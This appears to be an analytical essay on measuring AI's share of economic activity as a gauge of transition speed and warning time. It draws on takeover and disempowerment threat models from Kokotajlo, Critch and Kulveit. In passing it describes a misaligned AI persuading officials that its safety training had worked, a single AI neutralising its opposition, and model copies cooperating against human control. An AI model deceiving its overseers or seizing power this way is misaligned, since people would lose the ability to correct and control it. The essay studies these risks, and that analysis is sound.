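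The AI share works well for this route to dominance because the leader sells its output at market prices, and the share passes 10% while other countries still have most of the world's wealth and weapons. But it does not show which country is ahead. If AI does 90% of the work in both the leader and its rival, the AI share is 90% whether the leader produces 60% of their combined output or 99%. Observers should therefore also publish the leader's share of AI output. The AI share becomes harder to measure if the leader stops trading to protect its technology, because its currency then has no market exchange rate.

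### Kokotajlo's case against economic measures

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. One of his targets was Christiano's doubling test. He thinks the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the AI transition turns out, is what matters and will probably come before growth accelerates.

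The argument starts from the fact that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each requires certain abilities, and each follows those abilities after some delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to believe either, and gives several reasons why a point of no return might come first:

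- **Cost.** Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people. A single very smart system that costs $1 million a day could be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes.
- **Time.** Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
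- **Weak opposition.** An AI with bad goals would not have to defeat armies. It might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid.
- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reaches the market.

People using AI that has no goals of its own could also cause a point of no return. For example, a company or government that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the public argument about safety.

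Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet world output still roughly followed its ancient trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The comparison supports the claim that power can shift long before growth does. It is weaker evidence about timing, since the conquests took centuries and nobody can say exactly when they became irreversible. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

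He also objects to using growth to measure takeoff speed. He would call a takeoff slow if the period before the point of no return includes smaller failures to learn from, widespread concern about AI, and many different systems and projects, all in a world that is already changing rapidly. A long transition that begins after the point of no return would have none of these benefits.

### How much of this applies to the AI share

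The AI share is less vulnerable than GDP growth, because AI can take over a lot of work before growth changes noticeably. Kokotajlo suggests that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks to accelerate the world economy, and that this much automation could be enough to make a point of no return possible. If the point of no return came when AI did 20% of the work, there would be no warning from GDP growth, but the AI share would already have passed 10%.

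His argument about cost applies to both measures. In one of his scenarios, an AI as capable as a person costs $10,000 per hour of thinking and still neutralises its opposition. Running 1,000 copies all year would cost about $88 billion, or 0.07% of gross world product. The system that costs $1 million a day would add about 0.0003%. A single dominant AI does not need a large share of the economy if it needs only a few people to trust it.

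Delays in adoption are also a problem for the AI share, but much less so for the potential share. However, the potential share excludes work that AI could do only at a loss, so it would not include Kokotajlo's expensive AI. Outsiders' estimates of the potential share would also miss any AI that a developer keeps secret.

Kokotajlo agrees that the stock market value of leading AI projects would be a much better proxy than world output. Investors pay for expected profits, so a company's value can rise before its sales do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion by early 2026, although the supplement puts its 2025 revenue at only $14 billion. But market value depends on what investors know, and it doesn't directly measure how much work AI does.

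### Whether AI would earn trillions first

A common reply to Kokotajlo is that very capable AI would earn trillions of dollars well before it became superintelligent. There are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over the world, so some of the useful ones should come first. Companies also have strong reasons to sell what they build, since each new generation of models costs more to develop. FutureSearch similarly argues that the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* would be enormously expensive and would need a large new business in AI agents to fund it.

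Even if this is right, the default clock might start too late, because it starts only when AI's share of gross world product reaches 10%. Revenue of $1 trillion is only 0.8% of today's gross world product, and AI would have to earn about $13 trillion for its share at current prices to reach 10%. AI could therefore earn several trillion dollars and become superintelligent before the clock started. A lower threshold, such as 1%, is much better for detecting this kind of danger.

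Revenue in 2026 gives the reply some support. Companies are earning a great deal from AI that is not superintelligent, and faster than the scenario projected. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its revenue for the year will pass $50 billion, compared with Dean's figure of $45 billion for the leading developer. FutureSearch estimates OpenAI's current revenue at nearly $50 billion a year.

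But that is still far below trillions. In February, OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, or about 0.2% of today's world output (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of revenue in three years, so even less ambitious projections would have been remarkable. If the whole generative AI market tripled every year from its present $200 billion, it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half and $13 trillion in just under four years. The reply works only if superintelligence takes longer than that to arrive, or if revenue grows even faster.

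Unreleased models are evidence for Kokotajlo's side. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. The jump in performance was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

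By November the gap seemed wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was outpacing human control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

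This resembles the early part of *AI 2027*, in which the developer uses its best models internally and gives customers weaker ones. The resemblance does not show that a point of no return is near, and the motives partly differ. OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 mainly to concentrate on its own research, whereas many employees in Mills's report doubt that their companies can release the models safely. The effect on the AI share is the same in both cases, because a model that nobody can buy earns no revenue, however capable it is.

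Companies might choose something in between. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions the option of selling limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Some of the models' work would then show up in revenue, but customers would see only part of what the models can do.

Counting internal use at cost would barely change AI's share of the world economy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even if OpenAI used all of it for internal AI work, this would add only 0.04 percentage points to that share. To notice a single dominant AI at this stage, outsiders would need to know what the unreleased models can do, how many copies are running and which decisions their developers leave to them.

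## Applying the measure to gradual spread across many systems

When many AI systems with different users gradually take over work, companies sell most of what those systems produce, so most of that output has a price. The change is also slow enough for statisticians to track. The AI share is therefore easier to calculate than it would be for a single dominant AI, but it is harder to interpret because it combines kinds of work that change at very different speeds and doesn't show who runs the systems.

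### Why the whole economy can take longer than its parts

Suppose desk work makes up 40% of an economy and physical work 60%, with the weights fixed at their original values. AI's share of each follows the S-curve described earlier. In desk work it rises from 10% to 90% in four years. In physical work the same rise takes 20 years, and its midpoint comes 20 years after the midpoint for desk work. Counting from the moment when AI does 10% of desk work:

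| Year | AI share of desk work | AI share of physical work | AI share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 21% |
| 4 | 90% | 2% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| 14.7 | 100% | 17% | 50% |
| 22 | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| 29.3 | 100% | 83% | 90% |
| 32 | 100% | 90% | 94% |

The transition takes about 28 years for the whole economy, longer than for either kind of work alone. The measured period starts when desk work pushes AI's total share over 10%, about one year before the midpoint for desk work. It ends when the total share reaches 90%, about seven years after the midpoint for physical work. The midpoints are 20 years apart, and 1 + 20 + 7 = 28. If the midpoints came at the same time, the whole economy would take about 15 years, which is between the times for the two kinds of work.

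The 28-year figure alone could mislead people about how long they have to adjust. An accountant in this economy has about four years, while a bricklayer has 12 before AI does even a tenth of physical work. Baumann's comparison of the two halves doesn't reveal this difference. AI's share takes about 14 years to go from 10% to 50% and 15 to go from 50% to 90%, which looks like steady change, but the first half consists of three years of rapid change followed by more than ten in which the share rises by only 13 points. Observers therefore need to publish figures for each kind of work alongside the total.

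Desk work may well change first. In "Take-off", one of five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI agents can fully automate a wide range of desk jobs by early 2028. They spread faster than any earlier technology because they need no physical installation and use the same software as the people they replace.

Dividing the economy more finely is useful only up to a point. Suppose it consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, and every four months AI starts taking over another one and finishes within a few weeks. The transition takes a few weeks for each task but almost 27 years for the economy, and the order in which AI takes over the tasks matters more than any single duration. Tracking a dozen or so kinds of work, fixed before AI spreads, would be enough to show where the change is happening without producing a hundred separate durations.

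These figures use fixed weights. If the price of desk work fell to a tenth of its original level by year 12 while quantities stayed the same, AI's share at current prices that year would be 16% instead of 46%.

### One system or a thousand

Two economies can have the same AI share on the same date but differ in how concentrated that share is. A single system might perform 50% of all economic activity in one, while a thousand systems perform 0.05% each in the other. If one of the thousand goes wrong, a government can ban it and lose only 0.05% of economic activity. Banning the single system would mean giving up half of the economy's output, assuming the government could still enforce the ban.

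A concentration index tells the two apart. Let sᵢ be system i's fraction of all AI activity. Then

concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The single system performs all of the AI activity in its economy, so the index is 1² = 1. Each of the thousand systems performs one-thousandth of it, so the index is 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. Economists call this index the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave a market with too few companies. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized systems that would produce the same index.

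That number can be misleading when the systems are very unequal. If one system performs half of all AI activity and 500 others share the rest equally, the index is about 0.25, the same as for four equal systems, even though the largest system is 500 times the size of each of the others. It helps to publish the largest system's share of AI activity as well. Multiplying that share by AI's share of the economy gives the fraction of the whole economy that depends on one system.

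The Centre for Future Generations also separates speed from concentration. It builds its scenarios on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. In "Plateau", AI progress slows and small models tailored to local languages and communities run on people's own devices. In "Big AI", a few dominant companies consolidate control of capable agents. Both scenarios could have the same AI share, but their scores on the concentration index would differ.

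The two variables differ somewhat from the measures used here. "Fast" means that automated research rapidly improves what AI can do, which is closer to the potential share than to the AI share. "Centralised" means that a single actor dominates the development of advanced AI, so a world in which one developer supplies AI to every company would count as centralised.

### Thousands of companies, one model

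The index therefore depends on what counts as one system. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI to do equal amounts of work. Developer A supplies 800 of them, 600 with its main model and 200 with a smaller one. Developer B supplies the other 200 with a single model. Ten investment groups each own 100 of the companies.

| Level | Shares of AI activity | Index | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | How far a single fault could spread |
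| Developer | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | Who could alter or withdraw the AI |
| User | 1,000 shares of 0.1% | 0.001 | Who gives it daily instructions |
| Owner | Ten shares of 10% | 0.1 | Who receives the profits |

This is an extreme case of gradual spread when measured by the number of users, but it is close to a monopoly when measured by the number of developers. The difference could matter a lot if the main model has a hidden flaw, because 600 competing companies might all make the same mistake on the same day. If the model also has goals of its own, its copies might cooperate, which could mean that a single AI had been dominant in the economy all along.

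This combination of many users and few models is plausible. In "Take-off", most businesses choose ready-made models from major providers because adapting or hosting their own is more trouble. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that power may concentrate among chip suppliers and data centre owners, which would add more levels to the table.

The right level at which to count AI systems depends partly on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that rents out its model can change or withdraw every copy, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them all. In one ending to "Plateau", a research group removes the safeguards from an open model and hackers use the altered versions. Counting all of those versions as one model would show that they share weaknesses, but not that people have trained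 them to behave differently.

Counting owners could also become difficult, because some AI systems might in effect own themselves, a possibility the writer Scott Alexander raised in 2016. The model and developer levels are the most useful for deciding whether an economy is really distributed, whereas counting users alone would almost always make the economy look safe.

### The production web

Low concentration does not guarantee that people are in control either. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines how humanity could die out without any single AI or company being responsible.

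In the story, software first helps managers make more profitable decisions. It soon manages their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Those in materials, construction and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

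Each company in effect tries to produce as much as possible. People benefit from very cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are well defended. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

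Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details hardly matter. Managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers, but competition pushes companies towards full automation either way. Shutting down one company would achieve little, because others would take over its business. In this scenario a low concentration index is a bad sign, because there is nobody to negotiate with. Baumann argued similarly in 2017 that if AI resembles an economy, there is no unified agent to control, and steering it may be as hard as steering industrialisation was.

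The AI share depends on which jobs AI takes over first. Suppose managers do 10% of the work in a typical company and their staff do the rest. If AI replaces the managers first, it does about 10% of the work but makes nearly all of the decisions. If it replaces the engineers first, it might do more of the work while people still decide what to build. Measuring AI's share of management separately would distinguish these cases.

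The banks determine how long observers can measure the share. In the first version, human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to their own digital currencies. Auditors then have no transactions to examine. Suppose people produce $300 of a $1,000 economy, while automated companies sell $200 of goods to people and build $500 of new factories and machines for one another. The AI share is 70%. If the $500 disappears from the records, the measured share is $200 out of $500, or 40%, and an observer might conclude that people's share was rising again.

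In a later version, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular reports on how they spend their money. Countries with looser rules attract more automated companies, and their GDP booms. Observers could probably calculate the AI share throughout. It would pass 10% while people still ran governments and most companies, well before a shutdown would require a civil war. The share would rise early enough to be useful, but people would need a reason to be alarmed by it while they were getting richer.

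### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a rising AI share might itself be dangerous, since economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

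If AI replaces people in these roles, voters and consumers lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend money to change laws and public opinion, which helps them automate more. If a government tries to help by paying everyone an income from taxes on AI, people become dependent on the government as it stops needing them.

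Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring an "AI share of GDP" separate from both labour and capital, which is almost exactly what Baumann proposed. They don't explain how to calculate it, but suggest also tracking other measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

AI's share of economic activity is a better warning sign for gradual spread across many systems than for an AI that seizes power. In a gradual spread, people lose influence as they become economically unnecessary, and AI can make them unnecessary only by doing their work, which raises its share.

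Nobody knows what share is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for future research. The 10% and 90% thresholds are convenient for timing the transition but have no special connection to human control. If people's ability to change course shrinks as the share rises, a year near the start is more useful to them than a year near the end. A transition that takes ten years to go from 10% to 50% and another five to reach 90% would then be much safer than one that takes five years and then ten, although both take 15 years.

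The share also weights activities by economic value, which can be a poor guide to political importance. Suppose soldiers and police officers do 3% of an economy's work. If AI replaces all of them, its share rises by at most three points, but the government no longer depends on people who can refuse orders.

The share also doesn't measure whom AI produces for. AI could do 90% of the work in two very different economies. In the first, people buy 70% of the output with income from shares and government payments. In the second, they buy 10%, and the rest goes into computing infrastructure for purposes that benefit nobody. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could become richer in the second economy while losing influence over it, and that rapid GDP growth might hide the loss. For example, if people start out buying 70% of output, and their purchases double while total output grows tenfold,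 they end up buying 14% of the new total. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

Gradual spread can still be fast. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, the AI share could level off at 30% or 40%, as it might in "Plateau", and people would still do most of the work.

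### The case that people stay in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control even if AI continues to improve. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. A new AI method has little economic effect until someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. There is a limit to how fast each of these stages can happen. For example, factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

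Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. A widely used AI tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and checking the results. They expect companies to use audits, automatic shutdowns and limits on what each system can access, rather than have people approve every step, which would either become a formality or make a company uncompetitive. They think market forces will encourage such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business.

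The AI share could be the same under their forecast as under gradual disempowerment. Work that people only watch or approve is counted as AI's, so the share could reach 90% whether billions of people supervise AI effectively or their supervision is only a formality. Telling these cases apart would require other evidence, such as how often supervisors overrule AI systems and whether the systems then comply.

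The rule also handles supervision inconsistently. Suppose AI runs a warehouse that adds $100 of value, and the warehouse pays its own staff $30 to monitor the AI. The whole $100 counts as performed by AI. If the warehouse instead pays an outside company $30 for the same monitoring, its value added falls to $70, and the monitoring company's $30 counts as performed by people. The AI share falls from 100% to 70%, although the work is the same. If supervision becomes a major occupation, observers should credit it to people, whoever employs them.

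The main disagreement is about competition. Kulveit and colleagues think companies with strict human oversight will lose to those that hand more decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that industries have often cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the consequences. Among driverless car developers, Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. This is good evidence about industries where failures are obvious and someone is clearly responsible, but weaker evidence about a production web, where customers are satisfied and no single company causes the harm.

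Data on AI use do not yet show how long the transition will take. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that put generative AI use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours in August 2024. Two years later, the Harvard tracker's figure was 5.3%. Use has clearly increased from a low level, but the early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether the transition will take ten years or forty. The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early impacts don't prove that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

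Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They thought the field was nowhere near achieving this. Even if AI did learn to improve itself, they would expect regulation, slow-moving institutions and the need for real-world experiments to limit the effects. The AI share would then lag far behind the potential share.

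Slow adoption offers less protection against deliberate misuse. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal group could use AI to shut down hospitals while AI's share of the economy was still 1%. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that safety from misuse depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

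### The two scenarios compared

The table combines these results with those for a single dominant AI, including the system that doubled its output every month.

| | Single dominant AI | Gradual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Can observers calculate the AI share? | Yes, if the AI sells what it makes. Perhaps not, if it seizes power and stops trading. | Yes, while AI's work passes through ordinary markets. Not reliably, if automated companies trade in currencies that nobody can audit. |
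| What does it report? | A transition that may last only months, and that may begin after people have lost control. | A transition that may last decades, and that probably begins while people can still change course. |
| What does it hide? | Unreleased models, research inside the developer, and control of resources that people still work with. | Faster changes in some kinds of work, dependence on a few models or developers, whether human supervision is effective, and whom the output benefits. |

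## Recognising when the measure has broken down

The AI share can cross both thresholds even if AI makes no progress in between, and it can stay below 90% forever even if AI takes over nearly everything it is allowed to do. Problems like these can occur whether one AI dominates or many systems spread gradually. Most of them show up in figures that observers should be collecting anyway.

### When total output does not grow

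Suppose AI's output rises from $10 to $90 over four years while human output falls from $90 to $10, so total output stays at $100. The transition takes four calendar years but no economic time, because economic time measures growth in total output. When AI output tripled every year and people kept producing, an equally long transition took 63 economic years. Baumann noted this breakdown, though he sets aside temporary dips.

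Total output might even shrink. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over producing both, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

Imas also gives a numerical version. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, plus $38 that does not depend on income. Output is then

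38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Automation cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, so the average amount people spend from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Goods become 30% cheaper, but this raises the fixed part of spending to only $40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to $40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about $52.

If the AI share rose from 10% to 90% during that fall in output, the transition would take about minus 19 economic years. Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely because workers' share of income would have to collapse, people usually find new things to want, and governments would probably redistribute income before output shrank.

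Slow growth can also distort the clock. In one of Trammell's examples, each new good grows more slowly than the ones before it, and an economy with n goods grows by 5/n percent a year in the long run. Four calendar years equal 5.7 economic years with one good but 0.6 with ten, even though people with ten goods are better off.

The warning sign is an economic duration much shorter than the calendar one, and the best repair is to use calendar years. Observers who still want economic time can adapt a rule from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which compares each year's output with the highest output of any earlier year. If output falls from 100 to 80 and then recovers to 100, an ordinary economic clock runs backwards by 6.5 years and then forwards by 6.5, while a clock that moves only when output passes its previous peak stays still. This rule avoids negative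 durations but does not help if output is flat.

### When human output collapses

Suppose AI produces $5 and people produce $95. A war or pandemic then cuts human output to $9.50 but leaves the data centres running. The AI share rises from 5% to 34% with no progress in AI. The ratio of AI output to human output has risen tenfold, and a 171-fold rise would take the AI share from 5% to 90%. On a logarithmic scale, the disaster accounts for almost half of that rise.

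The new share accurately shows that AI performs 34% of the remaining activity, and the survivors may depend on that work. But the jump is not evidence that AI is advancing quickly.

Something similar happened to electricity in early 2020. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* explains that lockdowns reduced demand and so raised the share of renewables, whose output hardly depends on demand. Global electricity demand was 2.5% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. But the review also reports that renewable generation rose by about 3%, partly because of new wind and solar plants. The renewable share therefore grew by a factor of about 1.03 ÷ 0.975 = 1.056, and slightly less than half of that growth came from falling demand.

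Observers can split a rise in the AI share in the same way:

change in the ratio = change in AI output ÷ change in human output

If a disaster cuts human output to a tenth of its previous level and leaves AI output unchanged, the ratio of AI output to human output rises by a factor of 10 (1 ÷ 0.1). The whole rise comes from the loss of human output.

It also helps to publish AI output as a fraction of the highest total output so far. After the disaster, this figure is still 5%. In the flat economy with a total of $100, it rises from 10% to 90%, just as the ordinary share does. But this measure would be misleading if output shrank permanently because AI had replaced people. If AI did 95% of the work in Imas's smaller economy, the figure would be only about 50%. Neither figure can replace the other, but a gap between them is a reason to investigate what happened to human output.

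### When some work stays with people

If law or taste reserves 15% of spending for human work, the AI share cannot exceed 85%, so it never reaches the default measure's end point. Grubler measured the growth of canals from 10% to 90% of their final level. The same method here would measure the time AI's share takes to rise from 8.5% to 76.5%, but it works only after the final level is known.

It is hard to tell from early data where AI's share will level off. If two S-curves have the same initial growth rate, but one levels off at 100% and the other at 40%, the second is growing only about 8% more slowly when each share is at 5%. Measurement errors could easily hide that difference. A plateau can also be temporary. If the share stays at 40% for five years while companies develop better robots, then starts rising again, anyone who has declared the transition complete will have to withdraw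 the result.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would value 5% to 10% of today's economic tasks only if humans did them. Top chess players, for example, still earn money from tournaments although computers play better. If those tasks kept the same share of spending, the ceiling on AI's share would be between 90% and 95%. The default end point is 90%, the bottom of this range. If the ceiling were also 90%, an S-curve would approach the end point without ever reaching it.

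Their share of spending could change a great deal, however. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows this with a simple formula for how much satisfaction people get from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, so this is a mild taste for human work. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit. If each person has one unit of human work, spending divides as follows:

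| Machine-made goods per person | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 91% |
| 5 units | 48% |
| 10 units | 1% |

The limit that people's tastes place on AI's share therefore falls as machines produce more, and the share measured at current prices could drop from above 90% to almost zero.

Forethought nevertheless concludes that human work will probably not keep a large share of income. Natural resources may also stay scarce, and countries may keep spending on weapons because each wants more than its rivals. People also have limited time, so an evening with a human performer means giving up machine entertainment that may be far better. *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on the long-run effects of AGI, likewise finds that labour's share of GDP goes to zero even if people reserve some work for themselves, because growth comes from expanding computing and does not depend on that work.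 In that case the ceiling on AI's share would gradually disappear, and a transition that had seemed permanently unfinished would end.

Legal ceilings may not last either. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed the rules as futile. This is decent evidence that limits on AI may fail where its use can be hidden. It is weaker evidence about a law that requires a human judge, since anyone in the courtroom can see whether the judge is human.

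A likely sign of a ceiling on AI's share is that AI does nearly all of some kinds of work and almost none of others for years. Observers can prepare for this by also reporting how long the share takes to rise from 10% to 50%, which most ceilings would not affect. If the law reserves certain jobs for people, observers can calculate AI's share of the remaining work, using a list of reserved jobs fixed in advance. For example, if people keep 15% of all work, an overall AI share of 76.5% is 90% of the work open to AI.

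### When the share crosses a threshold more than once

Suppose the AI share passes 10% in 2032 and reaches 12% in 2034. After a serious accident that year, governments ban AI from hospitals and power grids, and the share falls to 6%. It passes 10% again in 2038 and reaches 90% in 2046. A dispute over legal liability pushes it down to 85% in 2047, and it passes 90% for the last time in 2049. The same history gives four durations:

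| | End at first crossing, 2046 | End at last crossing, 2049 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start at first crossing, 2032** | 14 years | 17 years |
| **Start at last crossing, 2038** | 8 years | 11 years |

People can quote eight years to make the transition look fast or 17 to make it look slow. First crossings are the best default because observers can recognise them at the time, whereas nobody in 2038 could know that the share would never fall below 10% again. Using first crossings is the same as tracking the highest AI share so far, much as Erdil and Besiroglu do with output.

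The resulting figure of 14 years doesn't show that a ban interrupted the transition, so observers should also report each reversal. Here, the share halved from 12% to 6% and stayed below 10% for about four years. Observers should ignore dips smaller than the margin of error, since a fall from 10.4% to 9.8% may be measurement error if the estimate could be off by a percentage point. They should also disregard a threshold crossing caused by a collapse in human output. Otherwise, a pandemic in 2030 could make the measured transition begin years before AI took over much work.

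### When AI systems produce for one another

Trade between AI systems does not always inflate the AI share. If two automated companies sell each other $250 of advertising and use it up, each company's purchases equal its sales, so neither adds any value and GDP doesn't change.

The result is different if the two companies buy things that last, such as robots or software, because these count as investment. According to Strassner, the updated national accounts also treat data as a produced asset when companies capitalise it. If each company buys $250 of data from the other and keeps it as an asset, GDP rises by $500, whether or not anyone benefits.

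Suppose people buy $100 of goods, of which humans make $60 and AI makes $40, so AI's share is 40%. Automated companies then make another $500 of assets for one another. AI now accounts for $540 of the $600 total, or 90%, although it does nothing more for people than before.

Economists have studied how such an economy could arise. *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines alike, as entities that absorb resources and supply services, and finds that an economy made up only of machines is feasible. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), ordinary companies create the problem by using AI to produce more AI. Some machines distort production in favour of machines, and these can displace machines that produce efficiently.

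*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest. If nobody can reliably tell mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants spread in every stable outcome of the model, until all activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption is zero. The takeover could be slow at first. If mutants start as 1% of all machines and the ratio of mutants to ordinary machines grows 20% a year, they will be about half of the total after 25 years.

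*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related outcome, the "Hollow Economy", in which AI agents take capital and computing to pursue targets that are of no use to people, and use up more resources than they return. But whether this output serves nobody depends on a moral judgement. The paper notes that someone who values people and AI agents equally could count moving consumption from people to AI agents as an improvement.

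The clearest sign is a fall in the fraction of output that people buy. In the example, people buy $100 of $600, or 17%, compared with about 70% in the United States today. An ordinary investment boom can also lower this fraction for a while, as when a country builds many power stations at once, but in that case people can expect to consume more later.

The best repair is to calculate AI's share of the goods and services that people and their governments use, tracing inputs back to whoever produced them. In the example, that share stays at 40%. This may be hard in practice. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, in an economy not firmly separated from the human one.

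Purchases made for people may also be a poor guide to what they want if AI does the shopping. Hadfield and Koh explain that AI shoppers' mistakes don't affect prices if each consumer is a tiny part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If a popular AI model favours one marketplace, its mistakes don't average out, and prices reflect the model's bias as well as people's preferences.

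### When there are no prices

If a single AI or a government planner owns every factory, most goods move between factories without being sold, so they have no market prices. One possible fix is to calculate the missing prices. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to an economy with no people in production or management. Consumers still buy finished goods, so those have market prices. For everything else, an efficient plan implies "shadow prices", at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

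Suppose consumers pay $20,000 for a car, and electricity is the only scarce input. Making an engine takes 10 units of electricity, and assembling a car takes one engine and another 30 units, for a total of 40. For both processes to break even, electricity must cost $500 a unit and an engine $5,000. We could use the same prices in an economy that still employs people. If AI runs the engine factory and people run the assembly plant, AI performs $5,000 of the $20,000 in activity, or 25%.

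An observer would need the planner's production data to do this, and the plan would have to be reasonably efficient. McAllester also assumes that doubling the inputs of a process doubles its output, which is only roughly true of real factories. Most importantly, someone must still buy the cars. If an AI seizes power and stops selling anything to people, there is no consumer price from which to calculate the other prices.

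Statisticians can also borrow prices from elsewhere. The Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023) values North Korean output at South Korean prices and assumes that value added is the same fraction of output as in the South. The bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 0.2% in 2022, but warned against comparing such figures directly with those of other countries. 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) argues that the method overstates value added because it ignores work the state makes people do for little or no pay.

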